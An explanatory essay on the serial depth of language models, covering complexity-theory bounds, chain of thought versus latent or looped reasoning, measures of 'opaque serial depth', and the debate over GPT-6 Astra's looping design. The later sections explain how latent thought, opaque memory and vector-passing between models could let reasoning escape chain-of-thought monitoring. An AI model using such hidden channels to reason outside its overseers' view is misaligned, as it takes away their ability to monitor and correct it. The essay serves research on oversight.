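Real models have a fixed size and receive inputs of limited length, so none of these theorems shows that a particular model must fail on a particular prompt. For a model with L layers and a prompt of n tokens, the bound for chains of lookups requires the product of heads, dimension and precision to exceed n^(2^(−4L)). With two layers and a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, which any network exceeds. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that, for a model with 28 layers, the bound rules nothing out until the prompt length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

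Some of the positive results even suggest that ordinary depths are ample. A construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* solves the cup problem with five layers, plus four more for each doubling of the list of instructions. It can therefore process 64 instructions with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80.

Trained models also find shortcuts, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes several. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a model can work out the answer for pairs in one layer, for groups of four in the next, and so on. If a fact from early in the text matters later, the model can look it up instead of carrying it forward step by step. It can also track two people's locations separately instead of updating a description of the whole scene. An agent restricted to a single pass may therefore do well on a problem that looks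 serial, if training has given it the right shortcut.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that leading language models are almost perfect on small graphs, and that transformers have more trouble learning connectivity on larger ones. In the cup experiment, networks with 24 layers lost accuracy after roughly 300 instructions, which is a realistic length.

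Kurtulush found a similar pattern in three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As problems required more dependent steps, the models' accuracy fell steadily if they had to answer directly but hardly changed if they could write out their reasoning. This contrast makes it less likely that accuracy fell because the longer problems were harder in other ways. The test only approximated a single pass, since most direct answers could be up to 32 or 64 tokens long. Kurtulush's assignment of whole benchmarks to complexity classes was also a rough judgment.

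Having too few serial steps may also change how a model fails. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models learn both quick heuristics and slower, more general procedures, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too few steps. If so, a strict limit on depth could make an agent's behavior more brittle without making its goals milder.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Mozer and colleagues make the most recent argument that depth matters in practice. Much of understanding a text is keeping track of a state, such as who is where or what a speaker has agreed to. If each new state depends on the previous one in an arbitrary way, it has to form in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many times the state can be updated in one pass.

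This can cause errors long before the top layer. In one example, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemma2-9B identifies this as a river bank only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at later tokens cannot use that result, so when a later question is whether he will find an ATM there, those layers again use the more common meaning, a financial bank. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this mistake much less often.

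Another of their examples is less convincing. They asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, and then "higher" to 70. A model could avoid this contradiction by comparing the new guess with its earlier answers, which takes very little depth. So the model failed to track the state, but not necessarily because it had too few layers.

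The tree method's usefulness depends on the size of the state. Combining two rearrangements of five cups is easy because a small table covers all 120 orders. For a state of 100 bits, the table for one arbitrary update would need 2^100 rows, so the tree method fails unless the updates have special structure. A logarithmic number of layers would therefore not be enough to compute the repeated scrambling function.

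Mozer and colleagues argue that looping layers only postpones the problem, because the state still moves up through the enlarged stack. To track an arbitrary state indefinitely, a model has to send results from deep layers back to shallow ones as it moves through the text. Transformers are practical to train at large scale because they process all the tokens of a training text at once, which a model with this feedback can't do. Mozer and colleagues therefore propose training a model in the usual way first and adding the feedback later. Today's models get their feedback mostly by writing tokens and reading them back, which Mozer and colleagues consider a wasteful way to keep track of everyday facts.

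## What a chain of thought adds

Within one pass, results move only upward through the layers. The model then uses the top vector at the last position to choose a token, and feeds that token back into the first layer as the next position in the text. A model that writes n tokens therefore makes n passes in sequence, and each pass can build on the results of earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues calculate how many consecutive steps a model with 96 layers needs for a text of 32,768 tokens. During training, the whole text already exists, so the model can process it in 96 steps, one per layer. To write the same text, the model needs 96 steps for each token, a total of 3,145,728.

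Each token returns only a little information to the bottom of the network. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it consists of thousands of numbers. Seventeen bits are plenty for the five-cup problem. The model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each pass only has to find the latest order and the next instruction and combine them. The model can handle the repeated scrambling function in much the same way. A scrambled value of 100 bits takes at least seven tokens, but once the model has written it out, it can start the next application from there.

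### Simulating machines and circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape, which a transformer doesn't have, so each token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position. It then finds the most recent earlier step at the same position and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

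Attention computes averages more easily than sums, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/6 after six. To compare these fractions, the network scales the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length 1, where x is the position and i is the number of steps. The scaling removes i, so both fractions give (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20. Two scaled vectors are equal only if their positions are the same.

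The proof assumes an idealized transformer whose numbers have on the order of log n bits, whose attention averages over the highest-scoring positions, and whose normalization step is slightly more flexible than usual. However, the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a newer proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as necessary.

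Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits in 2024. A model can evaluate any circuit of T gates in T tokens, because it can write the output of one gate per token and use attention to fetch the inputs for the next. The model may differ for each input length n, but its vectors need only on the order of log n entries, each with a fixed number of bits.

### What each number of steps allows

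For an input of length n, these results and the known upper limits give the following picture:

| Tokens written | What becomes possible | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing known beyond a single pass | TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages | Problems solvable in time of about n² |
| About n² | Finding out whether a directed path links two points of a network | Problems solvable in time of about n⁴ |
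| Any fixed power of n | Every problem in P | P |

The last row is an exact match, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as the first between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

The first row holds because a very short chain, though it adds some depth, has few possible texts. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible chains of 20 tokens, and only n possible chains of log₂ n tokens. A wide enough circuit can check them all at once, testing whether every token in each chain is the one the model would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, so the circuit finds it by using width instead of sequential steps. Short chains can still be useful in practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 20 tokens allow 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, which is too many to check.

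Beyond n steps, a large enough increase in the number of steps always makes more problems solvable. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable number of steps r ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers with r^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that transformers with r steps cannot. The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. The theorem carries over to transformers because transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, but the simulation is so slow that this argument by itself shows only that about r⁹ steps can solve more problems than r steps.

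Le and colleagues close the gap by padding the input with useless symbols. Suppose n^1.1 steps solved no more problems than n steps. If a transformer can solve a problem in n^1.2 steps, pad its inputs to length N = n^1.09. In terms of N, the same computation takes only about N^1.1 steps. By assumption, N steps would then be enough, and N is less than n^1.1. So n^1.2 steps would solve no more problems than n^1.1 steps. Repeating the argument would eventually contradict the coarse result. The method doesn't work for chains shorter than the input, and it proves that harder problems exist without giving a natural example of one.

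### How many steps a problem needs

The upper limits also imply how many tokens certain problems require, though mostly under unproven assumptions. Logarithmically many tokens are too few for the five cups unless TC0 equals NC¹, a class that most complexity theorists believe is larger. They are also too few for finding directed paths unless a machine with very little memory can do it. A number of tokens proportional to n is too few for some context-free languages (patterns with nesting, such as matching brackets) unless there is a much faster way to parse them. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who derive minimum chain lengths for a range of individual problems.

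The known methods still use much longer chains of thought than these limits require. For the cups, the obvious method writes one token per instruction, while the lower bound rules out only chains whose length grows logarithmically with the number of instructions.

A single chain of thought has to be long when a problem needs a lot of total work, not only when it needs a lot of serial depth. Each new token can use all the earlier ones, so a Turing machine needs time of about t² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors, to reproduce a chain of t tokens on an input of length n. If a problem takes at least T steps on a Turing machine, and T is well above n², the chain must have at least about √T tokens. A problem that takes a trillion steps would therefore need at least about a million tokens, even if most of the steps could run in parallel.

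### Node by node or layer by layer

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written reasoning with latent thought, in which a model feeds its internal vectors back in without turning them into words. Latent thought includes the looped transformers described earlier, which recompute the vectors at every position in each loop, and Coconut, which uses the model's last internal vector in place of the next written token.

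They represent a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and arrows show which results it needs. For example, take

(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) + (5 + 6) × (7 + 8)

This graph has seven operations, and its longest chain has three. A chain of thought can evaluate the graph node by node, writing 3, 7, 11, 15, 21, 165 and finally 186. A looped transformer can evaluate it layer by layer, computing 3, 7, 11 and 15 together in the first loop, 21 and 165 in the second, and 186 in the third.

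In general, Xu and Sato prove that the number of written steps needs to grow only with the size of the graph, and the number of loops only with its depth. Applied to the two agents from the first section, and counting the evaluation or revision of a plan as one operation, this gives:

| Computation | Written steps | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two products above | 7 | 3 |
| Seven operations, each using the last result | 7 | 7 |
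| Evaluating 1,024 plans and choosing by knockout | 2,047 | 11 |
| Revising one plan 1,024 times | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If the agent evaluates the 1,024 plans one at a time in a single text, a limit of 100 written steps would stop the search, even though its longest sequence of dependent operations is only 11. A limit of 100 loops would not stop the search if the looped model is large enough to hold all the plans at once. A cap on the length of one chain of thought therefore restricts total computation as well as serial depth, while a cap on loops mainly restricts depth. An agent that can write many chains in parallel avoids the restriction on total computation.

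A looped model can take fewer steps than a written chain of thought and still do more computation. In Xu and Sato's construction, the looped model may need n times as many parameters, where n is the number of nodes in the graph, so its total work, measured as steps times parameters, is greater than the written chain's. They still consider it fair to compare written steps with loops when the concern is waiting time. Most of the time spent writing a token goes to fetching stored data, which leaves many processors idle, and a loop uses them.

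The node-by-node method shows how many written steps are enough. Fewer may be enough, since a single pass can often work through several layers of a small graph. Xu and Sato prove that a written chain of polylogarithmic length is strictly weaker than the same number of loops if deeper circuits of the relevant kind can solve more problems, which most theorists believe. They cut a chain of (log n)² tokens into blocks of log n tokens. Each block is short enough to replace with a circuit of constant depth, so the whole chain amounts to a circuit of depth about log n. The same number of loops can evaluate circuits of depth (log n)². For an input of length one million, the depth is about 20 for the chain and 400 for the loops, ignoring constant factors. It also follows that no polylogarithmic number of written steps can solve a P-complete problem unless such problems have fast parallel solutions.

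Xu and Sato then trained small models on four problems with known parallel solutions. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements, as with the cups | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Deciding whether a path exists | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

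Six loops were enough for the rearrangements, while the written chain failed with 16 steps and succeeded with 32. The list had 64 instructions, so the model must have combined more than one per written step. The results fit the theory, but Xu and Sato picked tasks on which loops should do well, and a loop does not necessarily involve the same amount of computation as a written step.

### What random choices add

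A chain of thought has one advantage over latent thought. It can carry out a randomized algorithm, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, is deterministic until the model produces a token of its answer.

This matters for estimating how many solutions a problem has. For example, suppose each condition in a long list requires certain switches to be on and others off, and we want to count the switch settings that meet at least one condition. An efficient randomized method can get as close to the true number as one likes with high probability, but nobody knows an efficient deterministic one. Xu and Sato prove that if randomness is necessary for some counting problems of a broad class, a chain of thought with polynomially many steps can estimate answers that no latent model with polynomially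 many loops can. The same holds for picking a solution at random so that each is about equally likely. In an experiment on coloring the points of a network, the written chain spread its picks fairly evenly over the valid colorings, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set.

This advantage comes from the random draws, not from writing out the reasoning, since a looped model that received random numbers as extra input could also make random choices. The advantage also depends little on serial depth. In Xu and Sato's counting experiment, the number of samples was the number of reasoning steps per trial times the number of independent trials, so many short chains could collect as many samples as one long chain.

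### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also runs its network many times in sequence, starting from random noise and removing a little of it each time until an image or text remains. Liu and colleagues prove that these steps add far less serial power than one would expect from their number. If one pass of the network is within TC0, then under certain conditions every task the diffusion model can solve is also within TC0, even with unlimited steps.

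The reason is that the model approaches a fixed target. At each step the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy output should move to become more probable. A theorem by Gen Li and Yuling Yan limits how far the resulting distribution can be from the correct one after T steps. Liu and colleagues require this limit to be below one half for every input length:

c · ( d · (log T)³ / T + e · √(log T) ) ≤ 1/2 − δ

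Here c is a constant, e is the largest average error allowed in the score, and δ is a fixed positive number. d is the intrinsic dimension of the set of solutions at a chosen resolution, which is roughly the number of independent directions the set extends in. The same T, e and δ must work for inputs of every length. The network must have constant depth, polynomial width and a fixed number of bits per value. The average size of a solution must not exceed a fixed power of T. The positions to be filled in must depend only on the input's length, and converting the output into a final answer must take only a constant amount of computation, so that neither the choice of positions nor the conversion can solve part of the problem.

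If the score is perfect and d stays bounded, the left-hand side shrinks toward zero as T grows, so some constant T satisfies the condition. After that many steps, the model gives the right answer more than half the time. Further steps bring it closer to the target but don't let it solve new kinds of problems.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a circuit that is always right by running many copies with different random numbers and taking a majority vote. If the number of copies grows in proportion to the input's length, at least one fixed choice of random numbers gives the right answer for every input of that length. Finding that choice may take exponential time, so the theorem places the task in non-uniform TC0, which requires only that a suitable circuit exist for each length, though it may be very hard to find.

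The theorem doesn't cover tasks whose solutions grow in dimension as the input gets longer, and writing out a long chain of reasoning may well be such a task. A more general version allows slow growth in dimension, with a matching increase in circuit depth. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that estimate the score badly or serve some other purpose. In principle, a network that ignores the score could use the repeated steps to carry out any computation.

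Liu and colleagues point out that diffusion models also gain little from extra steps in practice. Image quality levels off at about 300 steps, and one language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. These are measures of average quality, so they provide little evidence about problems that need long chains. But the theorem shows that the number of consecutive passes is not a reliable measure of serial depth, which depends on whether later passes use intermediate results that could not have been available sooner.

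### A test on five benchmarks

Kurtulush's evidence that written reasoning helps most on problems with many dependent steps comes from tests of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B on five benchmarks. GSM8K contains school arithmetic and MATH contains competition mathematics. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge tests science, and HumanEval asks for short programs. Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark (164 for HumanEval), once directly and once after writing up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The accuracies in percent, without and with reasoning, were:

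| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Before most of the data came in, Kurtulush predicted that reasoning would help with mathematics but would have no effect on MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores, or would lower them. The gains in mathematics were very large, and scores on the other two did not fall. An early draft had reported that they did because of a scoring error. The program that read the answers took the first standalone capital letter from A to D, so it recorded A if a model listed the options before choosing.

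The lack of a gain on ARC-Challenge is weak evidence about depth, since direct answers were already 82 to 95 percent correct and the models may have seen the questions in training. Memorization doesn't explain the gains in arithmetic, because reasoning still added 60 to 65 percentage points to accuracy when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers.

On HumanEval, reasoning helped the largest model and badly hurt the smallest, and Kurtulush offers no explanation. The direct condition was also less strict here, because the models could write up to 256 tokens of code. A second scoring error had put the direct accuracy of Qwen 32B at 15.9 percent instead of 62.2. The paper's breakdown of HumanEval by depth still averages to the uncorrected figure, so it should not count as evidence that direct answers fail on deeper programming problems.

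The breakdown for GSM8K does match the corrected totals. Without reasoning, Qwen 32B solved 54 percent of one-step problems and 7 percent of those with seven or more steps, though there were only 14 problems in the last group. With reasoning, its accuracy stayed above 90 percent in every group. But GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, according to their creators, and these models have between 28 and 64 layers. The failures therefore more likely reflect what the models had learned to do in a single pass than a limit of their design.

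The experiment also does not separate serial depth from total computation. A model that reasons in up to 2,048 tokens can do far more computation than one that has to answer within 32, and Kurtulush acknowledges that total computation would explain the results equally well. Giving the models a few hundred filler tokens before a direct answer would have helped distinguish the two, since filler adds computation without adding serial depth.

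The length of a written solution is also only loosely related to the number of dependent steps. On MATH, the models wrote an average of 558 tokens for problems with one equation and 839 for problems with seven or more. Most tokens in a chain of thought evidently don't advance the calculation by a step, so the chain's length gives only an upper limit on the number of dependent steps the problem required.

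## How deep actual models are

A model runs a full forward pass to write each token, so the serial depth of an answer also depends on how many dependent steps a pass contains. The simplest measure is the number of layers, but a layer is a vague unit. It isn't obvious whether rescaling a vector counts as a separate layer, or whether an attention step is deeper than a matrix multiplication.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. Their interest is in oversight. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, which works best if the model can't do much long reasoning anywhere else.

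### Counting gates

The definition starts from a circuit whose wires carry numbers of a fixed precision. A gate may combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or apply a function made of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Adding n numbers in pairs therefore has depth ⌈log₂ n⌉.

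For a network with S parameters that computes the function f, the depth is

Depth(f) = minimum, over all circuits for f of size polynomial in S, of the longest path

The serial depth of a function f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, so a chain of steps that only reflects how somebody wrote the program doesn't count. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But the depth of any circuit that computes f is an upper bound, and all the published figures are upper bounds found this way.

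Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero:

| Layer | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

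The total is 9. The first hidden layer needs no additions because there is only one input, and the later layers add four products in two rounds.

For a language model, they treat a whole answer as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each token, and mark the points that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the readable points before it. If written tokens count as readable, this is the depth of a single pass, however long the answer is. The whole answer can be far deeper, but a reader sees a token after each pass.

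Deciding what counts as readable takes judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use what a point contains to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and asking whether training mainly pushed that point toward imitating human text. Training a model to solve hard problems weakens this second reason to trust that a point is readable, because it rewards any text that helps, whether or not people can follow it.

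### Gemma 3 and a mixture of experts

For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

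The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect on depth. For the 27B model, going from 1,024 tokens to the maximum of 131,072 increases depth by only 140.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, while a person may need hours. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 percent higher than those worked out by hand, because it misses some rearrangements that people notice. For example, it may count adding a constant as a separate step after a long sum, when the constant could be one more term in the sum.

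They used the program to examine a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many small networks that sit side by side. The model has 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion are active for any one token. Its calculated depth is 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The mixture model's figure is for a text of only 512 tokens, but this explains little of the gap, because by the formula in the table, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower its bound by only 128. A more serious problem is that the mixture model has only 28 layers and a plain design, so isolating the effect of the experts would require comparing it with an otherwise similar model without them. Still, extra experts add parameters without adding layers, so such models are plausibly shallower for their size.

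### Paths that bypass the text

In an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a context of T tokens, an opaque path can only go up through the layers, so its depth is on the order of L(log T + log D). Other designs allow longer opaque paths.

A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so a path can run along the text as well as up through the layers, and the depth can reach the order of (L + T) log D. In a latent chain of thought, the path can return from the top layer to the bottom at every step. If people can't read the vectors passed back, the depth of a transformer grows to the order of L(log T + log D) times the number of steps. If a model stores vectors in a lasting memory and reads them later, one session can build on the hidden work of another, and L, T and D no longer limit the depth.

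For a model with 100 layers and a text or latent chain of 10,000 steps, the longest opaque paths are roughly:

| Design | Steps through a layer or along the text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| Recurrent network | Up to 10,100 |
| Latent chain of thought | 1,000,000 |
| Opaque memory | No fixed limit |

The figure for recurrent networks can be far too high. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, points out that Mamba, a recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form that adds only logarithmic depth. This form combines neighboring updates to Mamba's state before applying them, much as neighboring instructions for rearranging cups can be combined. Developers usually run Mamba one token at a time, but that doesn't make it deep, because serial depth is the minimum depth over all circuits that compute the same function.

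Text diffusion models are harder to classify. They revise a whole passage many times, and if every draft counts as readable, their opaque depth is the depth of one revision. But people may find it much harder to follow an argument through thousands of words that all change at once than through a text that grows word by word. Redwood Research and Brown-Cohen et al. both acknowledge this weakness.

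### Which steps count as readable

Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose the depth of their models. It therefore looked for a standard that people can apply before training begins, with as little room for argument as possible. Under its standard, a written token counts as readable if four conditions hold:

- The model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as text.
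- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens without a human meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that its tokens stand for something else, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.
- Training does not send gradients back through the tokens, since this would shape them to suit the next pass regardless of what they mean to people.

The standard is deliberately lenient. Tokens count as readable even if ordinary later training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. A low figure therefore means only that long serial reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as human language, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it.

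### Why a limit on depth needs a limit on size

The two definitions also differ in the circuits they allow. Redwood Research's definition allows a gate to be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit to have at most 10²⁶ gates.

As with NC, depth means little without a size limit that excludes giant tables of answers. A table for every six-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10³⁰ rows, which exceeds the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring polynomial size. That requirement works for a family of ever larger networks but has no definite meaning for a single network. If a network's size S is a trillion parameters, S² is 10²⁴ and S³ is 10³⁶, and both are polynomial in S.

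Redwood Research estimates that 10²⁶ gates is about a million times more than today's leading models need. It considers a limit this loose harmless because complexity theorists doubt that moderate amounts of extra width can generally replace depth. The exact limit therefore matters little, but even a measure designed to capture serial depth alone has to include some limit on work.

### What the newer count shows

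Under these rules, Redwood Research's bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 in the table above, because each gate can do more. A single gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply a function to the sum, which takes three gates in a row under the older definition. Gemma's internal numbers also have only 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value.

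With these savings, each of the 22 layers that look back over a window of 512 tokens has a depth of at most 73. Each of the four layers that look back over the whole text has at most 79, and choosing the output token takes 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition and someone has worked equally hard to lower them.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens (S now stands for length, not parameters), Redwood Research gives this approximation:

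L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer has four in a row with about d terms or a small multiple of d, one into and one out of the attention step, then one into and one out of the feedforward step. Another sum runs over the tokens of the text. Of the remaining 17 units of depth, comparing two positions takes 7, the extra width of the feedforward step takes 2, and smaller operations take 8.

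A model with 100 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, processing a text of about a million tokens, has a depth of about 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the size of the vectors adds only 400 and doubling the length of the text adds only 100.

Redwood Research found no open model with an ordinary chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly. Across open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling depth takes 16 times as many. Under standard scaling laws, the optimal number of active parameters grows with the square root of training computation, so depth would grow with the eighth root of that computation. If training computation continues to grow fivefold each year, depth will grow by about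 22 percent a year and double every three to four years.

This forecast assumes that developers keep the same basic design. Running all of a model's layers twice before each token would double its depth, and 1,000 steps of latent thought would multiply it by 1,000. So far, developers have mostly increased serial computation by letting models write longer chains of thought.

### Where the count misleads

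DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, shows how a high figure can mislead. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. But the table holds only 16 numbers and the procedure has no learned parameters, so it can't contribute much to hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls the resulting figure a flaw in its definition. Without the rescaling, the longest path is 25 percent shorter. (The reduction is less than 12,200 because a different path then becomes the longest.)

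Larger gates would fix this case. Sixteen 32-bit numbers make 512 bits, so a gate with two 256-bit inputs could do the whole rescaling in one step. But such gates could also compute small learned parts of the network in one step, so the definition would need other changes too. Redwood Research would prefer to weight each path by the amount of computation along it, but it hasn't yet worked out how.

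Kimi-K3, another open model, is a less clear case because it uses a kind of recurrent attention that gives it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. Redwood Research considers this somewhat worrying, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

Depth also doesn't measure the danger from many models working together. Suppose a group of deeply recurrent models switches from exchanging readable messages to exchanging vectors. The longest opaque path may hardly change, but the amount of hidden computation the models can combine grows with the size of the group. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the largest total number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text. Like the limit on circuit size, this supplements depth with a measure of total computation.

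### OpenAI's statement about Astra

The depth of a commercial model became a public issue in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, runs part of its network several times before producing a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) described the reaction. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

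Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (*Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces the post). Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that he called the reporting confused but did not deny the use of looping.

Pachocki's statement rules out the most alarming possibilities, such as a model that runs for hundreds of passes before writing anything, but it is much weaker evidence against smaller changes. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, and Pachocki did not explain how he measured depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors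 without contradicting him. At the historical rate of growth, such an increase would take three to six years.

Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. Depth depends on the total number of layers the model runs through, whether or not some of them share the same weights.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than changes in architecture. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Published depth figures for both models would help settle the question, and Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture.

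### What models can do without writing

Depth limits what a pass can compute, but how much a model achieves within that limit depends on its training. Researchers can measure this by making a model answer immediately. *Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, June 2026) expressed the results as time horizons. For each model, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating success rate to the time people need for the same problems, with every benchmark weighted equally. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to one half. For GPT-5.5 it was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

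A follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, applied the method to Astra in September 2026. It used 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require only a single-token answer. The instructions told Astra not to plan or check anything and to begin its reply with the final answer, and Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. Here are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
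|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Hash functions | 4 | 20 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. It made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, but improved only slightly on Sudoku, which people also solve step by step.

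These results are too high to give a reliable estimate of the horizon. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks, so the fitted curve is nearly flat. The curve gives a horizon of 2.5 hours on the single-token tasks, with practically no upper limit. To get a usable estimate, the post added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate then fell to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

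A reader of the post objected that the upper end of the range comes almost entirely from the assumed failures. The data don't rule out that Astra could solve about half of new problems that take people two to four hours. He argued that the safest conclusion is that Astra's horizon, if it has a meaningful one, is probably above 8 minutes. The objection seems right, although it is reasonable to reply that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles. A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Among the benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the horizon ranges from about 15 seconds for the number puzzle KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task in monitoring other AI agents.

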